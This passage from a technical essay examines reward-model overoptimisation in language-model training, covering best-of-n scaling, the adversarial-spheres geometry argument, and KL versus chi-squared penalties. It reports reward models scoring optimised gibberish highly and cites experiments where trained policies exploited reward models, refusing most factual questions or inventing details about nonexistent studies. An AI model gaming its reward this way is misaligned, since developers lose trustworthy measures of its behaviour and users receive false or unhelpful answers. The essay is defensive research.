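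If p is 1%, 100,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million support at most 4.5σ. The KL worth using rises from 7.6 to 9.9 nats, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation.

The experiment tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The result recorded for each reward model was the highest average gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached for any n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward models, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The experiment also used the gold model to find the best n for each reward model, but a developer has no gold model to use when choosing n.

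The mathematical model leaves out generalisation, because its learner has no information about responses that nobody compared. A real reward model can do better by generalising from similar responses, but it can also do worse by giving an unfamiliar response too high a score.

### Rare errors that lie close to ordinary inputs

Zhang and colleagues found that a top-ranked reward model gave optimised gibberish average scores of 33.6 and 43.8 in two experiments, compared with 17.5 for reference answers written by GPT-5. Random tokens averaged −3.4, so testing the model on random tokens would have wrongly suggested that it was safe.

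*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) proposes a geometric reason why a search can find errors that random tests miss. It studies a classifier that has to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The radii were 1 and 1.3, according to *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019). Suppose the classifier is wrong on 0.1% of the inner sphere. The isoperimetric inequality implies that the errors are farthest from the other points when they all lie in one round cap. The table gives the distances in that case. They are the same or smaller for any other arrangement.

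| Dimensions | Half of all points are this close to an error | 99.9% of all points are this close to an error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| 4,096 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

In three dimensions, most points are far from the cap. But in 4,096 dimensions, the number of features in the LLaMA 7B representation, nearly every point is within 0.10 of an error, although the other sphere is 0.3 away. This is because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any equator. A cap containing 0.1% of the surface extends nearly to the equator, so it is close to almost every point.

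A low error rate therefore does not protect against small, well-chosen changes to an input. To keep even half of the points in 4,096 dimensions more than 0.3 from any error, the error rate would have to be below 10^−80, which no random test could confirm. A classifier could still be designed to reach such a rate. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that classifies these spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, after training on a modest number of points. It also notes that Gilmer and colleagues found it extremely difficult to train ordinary neural networks to resist such attacks in high dimensions.

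Part of the argument also applies to text. McDiarmid's inequality, a similar result, shows that if 0.1% of strings of 1,000 independently chosen tokens are errors, the average string is at most 59 token changes from an error. Tamber and colleagues' attacks on reward models were about this long, with plausible word swaps succeeding after an average of 49 steps.

But the tokens in a real response depend heavily on one another, and most strings within 59 token changes of a good answer are not sensible text. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao say that the features of meaningful responses usually vary in far fewer dimensions than the representation has, which would weaken the effect. Changing 59 tokens can also turn a good answer into a bad one, whereas moving a point along a sphere never changes which sphere it is on. The sphere example therefore illustrates how rare errors can be close to nearly every input,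 but we cannot infer from it how close a reward model's errors are to the responses a policy writes.

An attacker edits one response until its score rises, while policy optimisation changes the probabilities of all the policy's responses. The effect of reward errors on the policy depends on how much more often it writes overrated responses, so limiting how far the probabilities can move may help even if every response is close to an overrated one.

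### Keeping the policy where the reward model is reliable

Developers limit how far a policy moves, and recent measurements suggest that this prevents the worst outcomes. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama policies under a KL penalty against reward models from the same two families. Gold reward levelled off without collapsing, but by the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in learned reward had no matching gain in gold reward. In single runs with other penalties, gold reward fell from its peak by 0.067 standard deviations under a weaker penalty and by at most 0.007 under stronger ones.

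A stable average can still hide serious damage. Training Llama policies against the Llama reward model reduced the share of simple factual questions they answered correctly from 35% to 2%. They left 98% unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. Policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, compared with 83% for the Qwen policy and 95% for the Llama policy before training. The training prompts seldom included questions of this kind, so the average gold reward barely reflected either change.

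In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given KL, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold reward, though the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings. A developer still has to decide how much KL to allow without seeing the true reward.

KL also only weakly limits how often a policy produces rare responses, because it averages the logarithm of π/π₀, which is small even when the ratio is huge. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio and subtracts 1. Best-of-199 sampling has a KL of 4.3 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 99. Suppose one in a million of the starting policy's responses is bad but overrated by the reward model. A policy constrained only to a KL of at most 4.3 nats could produce these bad responses 36% of the time, while one constrained to a chi-squared divergence of at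 most 99 could produce them at most 1% of the time.

A limit on the chi-squared divergence also turns a small average error into a guarantee:

average error on the policy's responses ≤ √[ (1 + χ²) × mean squared error on the starting policy's responses ]

*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues with showing that a chi-squared penalty gives guarantees that a KL penalty cannot. These guarantees still require a small squared error. Some of the error also comes from people's labelling mistakes, which keeping the policy close to the data does not correct.

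Pessimism addresses the problem more directly, but the learner has to know where its reward model is uncertain. For a linear reward, it can compute this from Σ. For neural networks, developers usually estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among several reward models, which doesn't reveal errors that all the models share.

Fresh comparisons avoid this difficulty because they add data instead of estimating where data are sparse. Gao and colleagues estimate that covering the same total distance d in k rounds, with a retrained reward model for each, adds βd ln k to the gold reward. Wolf and colleagues, however, still saw some overoptimisation after four rounds. Checking responses against the gold reward during training can also help. Wang, Du and colleagues replaced the learned reward with the gold reward for a random share of responses and penalised those that the reward model had overrated.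 Checking 20% of responses instead of 2%, with proportionally smaller penalties, raised the policy's win rate by about 4 percentage points.

The final policy always trains against a reward model whose data came from earlier policies, so developers also need to test the final policy's responses. Testing a random sample of those responses gives a bound that applies to what users will see, as long as nobody trains the policy further or uses the reward model to choose among its responses.
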